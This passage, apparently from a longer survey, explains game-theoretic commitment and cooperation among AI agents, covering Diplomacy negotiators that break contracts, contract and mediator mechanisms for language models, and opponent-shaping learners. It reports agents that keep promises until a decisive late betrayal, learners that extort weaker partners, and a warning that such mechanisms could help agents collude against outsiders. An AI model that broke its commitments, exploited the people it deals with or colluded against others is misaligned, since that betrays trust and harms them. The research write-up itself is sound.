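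It is harder to tell whether messages carry information when language models write them, because the models write fluently whether or not anything depends on the message. *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) studies a language model acting as a manager, whose reviews are free and unverifiable but whose allocations affect real payoffs. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tests separately whether a language model in a repeated game responds to a message's strategic content, to the presence of any text, or to whom the message is attributed, since a message could affect the model even if its content didn't matter.

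## Commitment: binding agreements, broken ones and punishment

In the Crawford–Sobel game, the sender would like to promise to report the exact number, but cheap talk gives them no way to make that promise binding. A commitment is a restriction on one's own later actions that others can rely on. Some commitments remove actions altogether, and others lower the payoff from certain actions so much that the player won't choose them. A player can benefit from giving up options in this way because the other players will respond differently.

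### Why restricting oneself can pay

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The seller knows this, so the buyer cannot convincingly refuse to pay more than $16,000. The buyer can change this by making an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them. The refusal is now genuine rather than a bluff, and the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

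The bet works only if the seller knows about it and the buyer cannot undo it. Schelling points out that the seller might offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if they refuse, which would leave them with nothing. Two commitments can also conflict. If the buyer mails a binding final offer of $16,000 and the seller mails one of $19,000 before either letter arrives, neither can accept the other's price, and the sale falls through although both wanted it.

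The value of commitment can be calculated in a small game from Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm's 2006 work on computing the best strategy to commit to. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The row player earns 1 more from Up than from Down, whatever the column player does. The column player therefore expects Up and plays Left, and the row player gets 2. Up and Left is the only equilibrium. But if the row player can commit to Down and the column player sees this, the column player's best response is Right, and the row player gets 3.

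The row player does even better by committing to a random choice. If it chooses Up and Down with equal probability, Left and Right are equally good for the column player, and the row player averages 3.5 if the column player picks Right. To avoid depending on a tie, the row player can choose Down 51 per cent of the time. Right is then strictly better for the column player, and the row player still averages 3.49.

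The column player gets 1 both in equilibrium and when the row player commits to Down, but only about 0.5 when the row player commits to the mix. Commitment can therefore help one player take more from another, as it does for Schelling's buyer.

In two-player zero-sum games, commitment has no such value. By the minimax theorem, a player who announces an equilibrium policy in advance neither gains nor loses by it. One-sided commitment doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma either. If one player commits to cooperating, the other defects and gets a payoff of 5. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that cheap talk fails for the same reason, since defecting remains the better action whatever the players have said. The players can escape the dilemma only if each one's commitment depends on what the other does.

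### Contracts between Diplomacy programs

Diplomacy's rules give players no way to make binding agreements. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) first added binding contracts to measure their value, then made the contracts breakable. They started with no-press agents that had learned to imitate human games and then improved through self-play. Each agent has a policy network that suggests orders and a value network that estimates every player's chance of winning. To choose its orders, an agent samples candidates from its policy, simulates the orders other players might give in the same turn, and picks the candidate with the best average result.

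A contract between players *i* and *j* lasts for one turn and consists of a pair of sets, (Rᵢ, Rⱼ). Rᵢ contains the orders that player *i* may give next turn, and Rⱼ contains those that player *j* may give. Giving any other order breaks the contract. An agent that keeps its contract gives forbidden orders zero probability and scales up the rest in proportion. For example, if its policy gave three sets of orders probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the contract forbids the first, the other two get probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

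Kramár and colleagues tested two ways of reaching agreements. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, agents can propose only a peace contract. Each side agrees not to move into a province the other occupies, not to enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, and not to help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both sides propose it. An agent simulates the next turn with and without peace, and proposes peace if it improves the agent's own chance of winning.

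Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract fixes the exact orders of both players. Each agent may propose one contract to each of the other players, and then chooses one from those it has proposed or received. Two players have a deal only if they choose the same contract, so an agent that asks for too much is likely to lose its partner to another player.

The agents look for acceptable deals with the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory. It selects the contract with the largest product of gains,

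(dᵢ − dᵢ⁰) × (dⱼ − dⱼ⁰),

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the players' chances of winning under the contract, and dᵢ⁰ and dⱼ⁰ are their chances without a deal. Only contracts that benefit both players count. Suppose the players' chances without a deal are 10 and 20 per cent, and they can choose among three contracts:

| Contract | First player's chance | Second player's chance | Product of gains, in percentage points |
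|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19% | 21% | 9 × 1 = 9 |
| B | 15% | 24% | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| C | 11% | 27% | 1 × 7 = 7 |

The rule selects contract B. Contract A has a slightly larger total gain, but nearly all of it goes to the first player, so the second player would have little reason to choose it.

In a real game, the agents can only approximate this rule. A player has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal sets of orders each turn, so the agents compare a small sample of possible contracts. Estimating what a player would get without a particular deal is also hard, because that player might make a deal with someone else. The agents therefore simulate bargaining between every pair of players and repeatedly revise their estimates.

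Kramár and colleagues played 10,000 games with each possible mix of negotiators and silent agents. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents with exact-order contracts, and up to 56 per cent more often with peace contracts. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators. Only one player can win Diplomacy, so this advantage came at the silent players' expense. The figures measure the value of belonging to a group that can coordinate, and do not show that contracts benefit every player.

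### Breaking the contracts

The researchers then restored the normal rules and introduced a Simple Deviator, which makes deals like any other negotiator but chooses its orders as if it had made none. Even this agent won significantly more often than the agents that kept their contracts.

A second agent, the Conditional Deviator, takes advantage of its partner's reliability. It assumes that the partner will keep the contract and compares its own best orders under the contract with its best orders overall. If breaking the contract offers any improvement, it breaks it. For example, if a partner has agreed to move an army away from a border province, the Conditional Deviator can plan an attack on that province on the assumption that the army will be gone. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that kept their word.

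The deviators agree to a contract before they choose their orders, so although they later break their promises, they don't lie in the sense of contradicting a plan. A test for insincere promises would therefore miss them.

### Refusing to deal and sanctioning

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. The first was an agent that refuses to make any more deals with a player who has broken a contract with it. The second was a Sanctioning Agent, which also tries to make the deviator lose. For the rest of the game, it chooses orders that maximise

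Vᵢ − αVⱼ,

where Vᵢ is its own estimated chance of winning, Vⱼ is the deviator's, and α is the weight it puts on punishment. The researchers set α to 1. Suppose one set of orders would give the agent a 20 per cent chance of winning and the deviator 25 per cent, while another would give them 17 and 15 per cent. The scores are −5 and 2, so the agent picks the second set. It gives up three percentage points of its own chance to take ten from the deviator.

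Refusing to deal greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Sanctioning worked better still. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents. Neither defence puts agents at a disadvantage when everyone keeps their contracts, because the agents then behave exactly like ordinary negotiators.

An agent punishes only players who break a contract with it, so a player who cheats one partner can go on dealing with the other five. These agents keep no shared record of who can be trusted, whereas people often avoid someone who has cheated a third party.

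### A deviator that waits

The Conditional Deviator is easy to punish because it breaks contracts early and for small gains. The researchers therefore built a Learned Deviator and tuned it against six Sanctioning Agents. It keeps every contract until a turn when breaking one would raise its chance of winning by more than a set threshold and the threat of retaliation is below another threshold. It then behaves like a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game.

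To measure that threat, the agent considers its best contract-breaking move and estimates each player's chance of winning afterwards. It takes either its strongest contract partner's chance or the combined chance of everyone other than itself and that partner, whichever is smaller. The result is low if the partner is too weak to retaliate, or if the game has become a race between the two of them and the partner would soon be fighting the agent anyway.

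The table gives the results for the best thresholds the researchers found.

| | Peace contracts | Exact-order contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the break, in games that had one | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of those games, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Share of those games the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent, over all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

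The 1.7 per cent advantage in the last row is tiny. If every game had one winner, the deviator would win about 14.5 per cent of games and each Sanctioning Agent about 14.3 per cent. Chance could explain much of this difference. The researchers tested each pair of thresholds in more than 40,000 games, which would leave a standard error of up to about 1.4 per cent, and picking the best of many settings tends to exaggerate how well that setting performs.

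Kramár and colleagues conclude that sanctioning made communication almost entirely truthful. This is correct as measured by the share of contracts kept, but that share is a poor measure of how far a partner could rely on the agent when it mattered. The Learned Deviator has a nearly perfect record because it makes many contracts and breaks them only near the end, when its partners can do little about it. It won more than half of the games in which it broke a contract, compared with about one in seven overall. Part of this difference must come from when it chose to break contracts, since it was probably already doing well in those games.

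People who play Diplomacy also sometimes keep their promises until a decisive betrayal late in the game. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the game may explain the similarity, because it rewards breaking an agreement when the victim can no longer respond.

The experiment shows that agents do better by keeping promises when nearly all the others are certain to punish a breach. It does not show that agents would learn to punish, because the designers wrote the sanctioning rule and the Sanctioning Agents could not drop it when it hurt their own results. The policy and value networks also stayed frozen. The researchers tuned only two thresholds for the Learned Deviator, using a grid search, so an agent free to change its whole policy might have found better ways to exploit its partners.

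Agents that could keep learning would have reasons to abandon the arrangement. Punishing a deviator lowers an agent's own chance of winning, and lowers it more when many players break contracts, so an agent might do better by leaving the punishment to others or by breaking contracts itself. Kramár and colleagues examined both possibilities and found that the population of Sanctioning Agents was close to an equilibrium but not at one. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents might make cooperation more stable, as reciprocity can in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

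Breaches were also unusually easy to detect, because a contract listed exactly which orders were permitted and every player's orders became public at the end of the turn. With a vaguer promise, such as "I'll help you in the south", a Sanctioning Agent would have needed to judge whether a particular move broke it, and a mistake could have started a feud between two players who had both acted in good faith.

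### Contracts that change the payoffs

A contract can penalize actions instead of removing them. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies agents that sign agreements to transfer rewards to each other. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, the contract requires any player who defects to transfer 1.5 units of reward to the other. If both defect, the transfers cancel out.

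| Players' actions | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| First cooperates, second defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Without the contract, defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating whatever the other does, but with it, cooperating earns 0.5 more. Both players should sign, because they can then expect −1 each instead of −2. Nobody can break this kind of contract. A player can still defect but then incurs the penalty, like Schelling's buyer with the bet.

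Payments make some agreements possible that restrictions alone do not. In one of the researchers' simulations, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars approaching a point where lanes merge. The ambulance loses 100 for each moment of delay, while each car loses only 1. The cars would reject a contract that only restricted their driving, because they would lose by holding back. But the ambulance gains enough from getting through to pay them to wait.

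One player can sometimes solve the problem alone by promising a payment. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) extended Conitzer and Sandholm's work to leaders who can make such promises. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which the first player earns 1 from a safe action and nothing from a helpful one, while the second can earn 10 only if the first is helpful. If the second player commits to paying 5 for help, both end up with 5. But Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier work showing that one-sided promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Later designs therefore require players to accept a contract before it takes effect.

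Christoffersen and colleagues let one agent propose a contract, which any other agent can veto. For games in which all agents can see the full state, they proved that every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward if contracts can attach large enough payments to every situation and combination of actions. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of policies that forms an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

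A high total reward can still be divided unfairly. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the proposer could add a signing fee of 1. The other player would then get −2 in total, the same as without a contract, and the proposer would get 0. The proof relies on the proposer taking the whole gain. If two or more agents can make proposals, the total may fall short of the maximum, because an agent may worsen the starting position to get a better deal later.

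The theorem also seems to have a gap. If every agent expects another to veto, none can change the outcome by accepting, so rejecting every contract is stable too. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that in their own version, it remains an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect.

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In one of them, Cleanup, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing. Under the contracts, the other agents gave an agent up to 0.2 in reward for each piece of waste it removed. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that could sign contracts reached full cooperation at every group size, while agents that trained separately or could only give each other gifts did not.

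Cleanup with four or eight agents was too hard for standard training because the agents had to work out which contracts to offer while still learning how to act under them. The researchers therefore split training into two stages. The agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts. The researchers then froze this behaviour while the agents learned which contracts to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, this method did at least as well as a single controller that chose everyone's actions to maximise the total reward, except in a two-agent game where the agents had so much space that they hardly got in each other's way.

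In some games, selfish agents with contracts even achieved a higher total reward than the central controller. The controller probably learned poorly because it had to choose among so many combinations of all the agents' actions. A perfect controller would have done at least as well as the agents, since it could have copied anything they did.

Designing the contracts took a lot of human judgement. The researchers decided in advance which actions mattered in each game and what form the contract would take, so the agents only had to agree on one number, such as the price of cleaning. The simulation also enforced every payment. Agents in the real world would need something like a court or an escrow account, and a way to determine who had done what.

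### Programs that can read each other

Players can also make their commitments depend on each other by showing each other their source code. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program to play the game on their behalf, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

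If both players submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who switches to a different program will face defection and get at most 1. Both players submitting this program is therefore an equilibrium, even if the game is played only once.

The rule is fragile because one extra space in a program will trigger defection, even if the program behaves identically. Players also need proof that the code they read is the code that will run. Even this might not be enough for a neural network, because its code is mostly a long list of numbers and its behaviour is hard to predict from them. Two copies of a self-play agent would pass the test for identical text, but ordinary self-play gives them no way to read each other's policies, so they cannot make their cooperation depend on the match.

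### Commitment devices for language models

Tewolde and colleagues left readable code to future research but tested four other mechanisms on language models. In one, players could sign contracts for payments, and in another, they could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan was public. A mediator for the prisoner's dilemma might cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who delegate get 3 each, while a player who refuses when the other delegates gets at most 1. The other two mechanisms relied on memory instead of commitment, with players either meeting the same partner repeatedly or seeing a new partner's record.

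The researchers told each of six model versions, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, to maximise its own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which individual and group interests conflict. In the games with contracts or mediators, every participating model proposed a contract or mediator, the group voted, and the winning proposal applied to the game.

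The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column comes from a simulated population in which the more successful models gradually became more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After the population adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Partner's record only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Partner's record and earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not tested |
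| Repeated play with one partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation if players can see enough of each other's history and expect to play for long enough, but in practice their results differed widely. Contracts may have done best because, once a good one was in force, cooperating was often the best action whatever the others did, so a model did not have to predict their behaviour. The contracts that models proposed achieved this 94 per cent of the time in a public goods game and 81 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Mediators did less well at first because GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to them.

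The last column shows how much the available commitments affect which models succeed. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models shrank as a share of the population and payoffs fell further. With contracts or mediators, the models that used them well came to dominate the population and cooperation became almost complete. The models did not learn; only their shares of the population changed. The researchers ran each combination of models only three times, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any single pairing.

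The models' most common stated reason for cooperating was their own payoff, and nearly all of them defected when there was no mechanism, so these results do not show that the models are trustworthy. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms could help agents collude against outsiders. Kramár and colleagues' negotiators did something similar when they won games at the silent players' expense.

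A language model can lose heavily by relying on an agreement that nothing enforces. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents, each run by one of three language models, announce their choices before playing the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally and each person gains by ordering the expensive meal. Llama 4 Maverick tended to order the cheap meal when the others said they would, as if their announcements were binding. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 treated announcements as non-binding. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned an average of 0.82 per round, compared with 2.37 for each of the others. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they each earned 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. If everyone had ignored the announcements and ordered the expensive meal, each agent would have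 earned 2 per round.

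## When self-play learns to cooperate in repeated dilemmas

Players without a contract may still cooperate if they expect to meet again. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet round after round, so a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. This threat can make trust worthwhile, but self-play agents often fail to discover it.

### How future play can sustain trust

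Suppose both players follow grim trigger, where each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Let a payoff in the next round count γ times as much as the same payoff now. We can also interpret γ as the probability that there will be another round.

With the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 against 0 if only one defects), permanent cooperation is worth

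3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3 / (1 − γ).

A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + γ / (1 − γ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which gives γ ≥ 1/2.

The players must also not know when the game will end. In a known last round, neither has anything to lose by defecting. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore brings no future reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

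Milder punishments require more patience. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift", cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

| Policy | Weight on the future needed | If one of two copies defects by accident | Average payoff against constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | At least 1/2 | Both end up defecting forever | 1 |
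| Tit-for-tat | At least 2/3 | They take turns defecting | 1 |
| Pavlov | Impossible with these payoffs | Both defect once, then cooperate again | 0.5 |

Pavlov returns to cooperation too quickly to deter defection here. A player who defects against it gets 5 and then 1, instead of 3 and then 3, and the first sequence is worth more for any γ below 1.

Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, no matter how much the players value future rewards. Whether agents learn to cooperate therefore depends on how they learn.

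### Why independent learners usually defect

An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to raise its own expected payoff and treats its partner as fixed. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two policies' parameters, and δ is the step size, the first learner's update is

change in θ₁ = δ × ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where ∇₁V₁ is the rate at which its payoff changes with its own parameters. Researchers call this a naive learner.

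Early in training, a partner with a nearly random policy cooperates about half the time, whatever the learner did before. Always cooperating with such a partner earns an average of 1.5 per round, while always defecting earns 3. Both learners therefore shift towards defection. Once both defect regardless of what happened before, a learner that tries cooperating gets 0 instead of 1.

A naive learner's update ignores how its behavior affects its partner's training. It holds the partner's parameters, θ₂, constant, so it doesn't account for the fact that repeated defection teaches the partner to defect. A naive learner could learn to cooperate with a partner that already played tit-for-tat, because that partner would punish defection within the game, but two naive learners rarely learn to cooperate with each other.

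*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) reports that standard self-play failed to find lasting cooperation even under very favourable conditions. It attributes this to constant defection often having a larger "basin of attraction", meaning that more starting policies lead to it.

### Shaping what a partner learns

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, added the missing effect to the update. Their method, LOLA, assumes that the partner is about to take one naive learning step of size η, and takes account of how the agent's own policy changes that step:

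change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

In the second term, ∇₂V₁ is the effect of the partner's policy on the agent's payoff, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is the effect of the agent's policy on what the partner learns.

A simplified example shows why the new term favours reciprocity. In Foerster and colleagues' version of the dilemma, each player gets −2, plus 2 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. Suppose player 1 returns a cooperative move with probability *r* and otherwise defects, while player 2 cooperates with probability *q*. Over a long game, their average payoffs are

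V₁ = −2 + q(2 − r) and V₂ = −2 + q(2r − 1).

Player 2 benefits from cooperating more if *r* is above 1/2. But a naive player 1 reduces *r*, because returning cooperation lowers its own payoff and its update leaves out the effect on player 2's learning. LOLA adds the term 2η(2 − r) to this update. If *q*, *r* and η are all 0.5, the naive term is −0.5 and the LOLA term is +1.5, so player 1 learns to reciprocate more.

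In 50 training runs with exact calculations, the researchers classed 81 per cent of LOLA policies as tit-for-tat, compared with 20.8 per cent of naive ones. LOLA agents earned an average payoff of −1.06 and naive agents −1.98, where mutual cooperation would earn −1 and mutual defection −2. The naive agents' payoff shows that they almost never sustained cooperation, even though about a fifth of their policies were classed as tit-for-tat.

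Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA on the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a small grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. This fell to about 60 per cent when each agent had to estimate the other's policy from the other's play instead of reading its parameters.

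LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduced M-FOS, which treats a partner's whole course of training as one long game and learns to influence that training. The table gives average payoffs during 100 rounds of learning in the same dilemma.

| First learner | Second learner | First learner's payoff | Second learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
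| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS cooperates with a copy of itself but scores higher by exploiting weaker learners. Against a naive learner, it plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then alternates between defecting and a policy that resembles extortion. The naive learner ends up with less than it would have got by always defecting.

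An extortionate policy makes cooperation worthwhile for the partner but keeps most of the gain. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such policy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 if only it cooperated, 7/26 if only it defected, and 0 after mutual defection. A partner who always cooperates gets about 1.91 per round, while the extorter gets 3.73. The partner can't do better by resisting, since constant defection would earn it only 1. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) found similar policies in longer and more complex games.

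LOLA can also fail when both agents use it, because each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant". In the game of chicken, two players drive at each other and lose 100 each if neither swerves. Two LOLA learners averaged −85.96 because each kept driving straight to make the other swerve.

### Why exploitable partners can help

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains how the ability to extort can lead to cooperation. The paper's agents maximise reward over many consecutive games while their partners learn between games. The agents don't need to see a partner's parameters or know its learning rule.

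The method has to give each action the right credit for its effect on the partner's learning. Suppose a partner updates its policy after every batch of B parallel games. A single action influences only about 1/B of that update, but the new policy then affects all B games. The credit for an action is therefore

(1/B) × (remaining reward in this game + reward from all B games in later batches).

The method sums this credit over the parallel games. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game, which Meulemans and colleagues say hides the benefit of influencing the partner. In their neural network experiments, agents trained with M-FOS ended up defecting, while those trained with the new method cooperated.

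Against naive learners, the learning-aware agents learned to extort. But when two extorters met, each responded to the other's pressure by cooperating more, and continued training led to mutual cooperation. A mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, while a group of only learning-aware agents kept defecting. Without naive learners to observe, they had no evidence that reciprocity could teach a partner to cooperate.

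This also explains a weakness of LOLA. When Meulemans and colleagues made it look many learning steps ahead, each agent imagined a partner so easy to influence that the agents learned to extort each other, and their payoffs fell. When LOLA looked only a few steps ahead, the imagined partner stayed close to the real one, which resisted extortion.

They also tested the method in a two-player version of Cleanup, a game in which someone must clean a river before apples will grow. Agents can "zap" each other, which freezes the target for a while. Agents trained with the new method zapped each other less and shared the cleaning more fairly than those trained with earlier methods. They got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, but those partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the earlier methods.

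### Learning to work out who the partner is

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents could learn to cooperate without a special method for predicting a partner's training. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed policy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Every game lasted 100 rounds. The agents remembered the whole game but had to infer which kind of partner they had from its moves.

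To do well against so many fixed policies, an agent must adapt to its partner during the game. This makes it a kind of fast learner, which another agent can extort. Weis and colleagues tested each step separately:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed policies, and it learned to find the best response within a game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
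3. They trained two extorters against each other, and both became more cooperative.

In the full experiment, agents trained with either of two learning methods came to cooperate. They fell into mutual defection if they trained only with other learners, or if the researchers told them at the start of each game whether the partner was a learner and, if not, which fixed policy it followed. Agents with this information didn't need to adapt during the game, so others had no adaptation to exploit.

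The result is less secure for one method, a standard technique called advantage actor-critic. When the researchers started two of its extorters together, the pair moved towards cooperation but in some runs later returned to defection. Its extorters also exploited partners more effectively, earning about 1.25 per round from a frozen partner in a game where mutual cooperation earns 1. An agent that learns to cooperate in this way may still exploit a partner that adapts without pushing back.

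### Rewarding concern for others

Designers can instead add other players' payoffs to an agent's objective. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model from behavioural economics. With N players, agent *i* receives

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, and the sums run over the other agents. The α term penalises the agent for having less than others, and the β term penalises it for having more. The researchers compare these terms to envy and guilt.

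In the prisoner's dilemma, guilt reduces the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 5 − 5β. Cooperating with a cooperator still earns 3, so it is better when β is above 0.4. But defecting against a defector still earns 1, while cooperating earns 0. The game becomes a stag hunt, so agents may still settle on mutual defection.

The researchers used groups of five agents and averaged rewards over recent steps, because players in a longer game get their rewards at different times. In Cleanup, groups of guilty agents found a solution in which two agents regularly cleaned the river. When the researchers delayed the guilt penalty, the benefit disappeared. This suggests that guilt helped by alerting agents early to harm that would otherwise have shown up much later.

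Envy worked better in Harvest, where apples grow back only if enough remain nearby. Agents could give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50, and a single envious agent could prevent overharvesting by fining the others. However, the fines wasted much of what the group gained.

Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". Cooperation in Cleanup required nearly all the agents to feel guilt. An agent without it could collect apples while the guilty ones cleaned. Guilt gave the cleaners no reason to object when they fell behind.

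McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It describes how an agent would like rewards to be divided as an angle:

U = own reward − w × |preferred angle − actual angle|,

where the actual angle is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own, and *w* is the weight on this preference. At 0°, an agent wants all the reward for itself. At 45° it wants an equal split, and at 90° it wants everything to go to others.

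The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. The table shows the group's total reward in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest where a patch of apples dies once its last apple is gone.

| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | 588 | −10 |
| All preferring equality (45°) | 666 | 1 |
| All altruistic (90°) | 1,553 | 564 |
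| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

The altruistic populations did well as a whole, but most of the reward went to a small number of agents, so altruism can produce very unequal results even without a selfish outsider. The comparison somewhat favours altruists because the researchers chose *w* by testing which values worked best for the altruists. Results also varied considerably between populations, with a standard deviation of 561 for the best Cleanup result.

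### Learning whom to punish

Punishing defectors makes an agent harder to exploit but, as with the sanctions in Diplomacy, each agent may prefer to leave the cost to others. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, built punishment into the agents. An agent's total reward is

own reward − c × (punishment it gives) − d × (punishment it receives),

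where *c* is the cost of punishing and *d* is the size of the fine.

Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. It then counts an action as defection if the network gives that action a higher probability than random choice would. More harmful actions bring larger fines. If earlier fines haven't reduced a player's defections, the agent punishes that player less often.

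In a public goods game, a large enough fine for not contributing can make contributing the better choice. Suppose five players each decide whether to contribute 1 to a pool, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of their own contribution and so loses 0.4. If each of the four others fines a non-contributor *d*, contributing is better when 4*d* > 0.4, or *d* > 0.1. In simulations, agents cooperated fully at all tested punishment costs once the fine reached 0.3. At 0.2, they did so only if punishing cost no more than 0.4.

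In the Coin Game, the agents earned a combined reward of 24.6. Replacing the network trained to identify harmful actions with a random one reduced this to 0.01, so identifying those actions was essential. Fixing the probability of punishment at 1 made almost no difference in self-play, because copies of the agent soon stopped defecting and there was little to punish. The adjustable probability mattered against stubborn defectors because it kept the agent from losing reward on fines that didn't work.

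The agents learn what harms them, but a fixed formula determines how they punish it, much as a fixed rule governed the sanctions in Diplomacy. When Tang and colleagues gave ordinary learners a punishment action and left its use to training, the learners didn't learn to deter defection in the Coin Game. The method also defines defection as harm to the punisher, so an agent could punish a legitimate competitor, or someone who stops the agent from exploiting a third party.

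### When simple self-play reaches cooperation

Self-play can sometimes escape mutual defection without any of these additions. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved this for two copies that use Q-learning and share one table of estimates. For each outcome *s* of the previous round, the table estimates the long-run value of each action *a*. After receiving a payoff *r* and reaching a new outcome *s′*, the learner makes the update

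Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α is now the learning rate.

The proof shows that the copies can move from constant defection to Pavlov. For Pavlov to be stable, γ must exceed the gain from defecting against a cooperator divided by the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With the usual payoffs this ratio is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so Pavlov cannot be stable. If the highest payoff is 4 instead of 5, Pavlov is stable for any γ above 1/2.

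Suppose the highest payoff is 4, γ is 0.6 and the learning rate is 0.1. The copies start by defecting, with these estimates:

| Previous round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 4 | 5 |
| Both cooperated | 6 | 7 |

Defecting also has the higher estimate after the other two outcomes. If the copies always choose the action with the highest estimate, learning has three phases:

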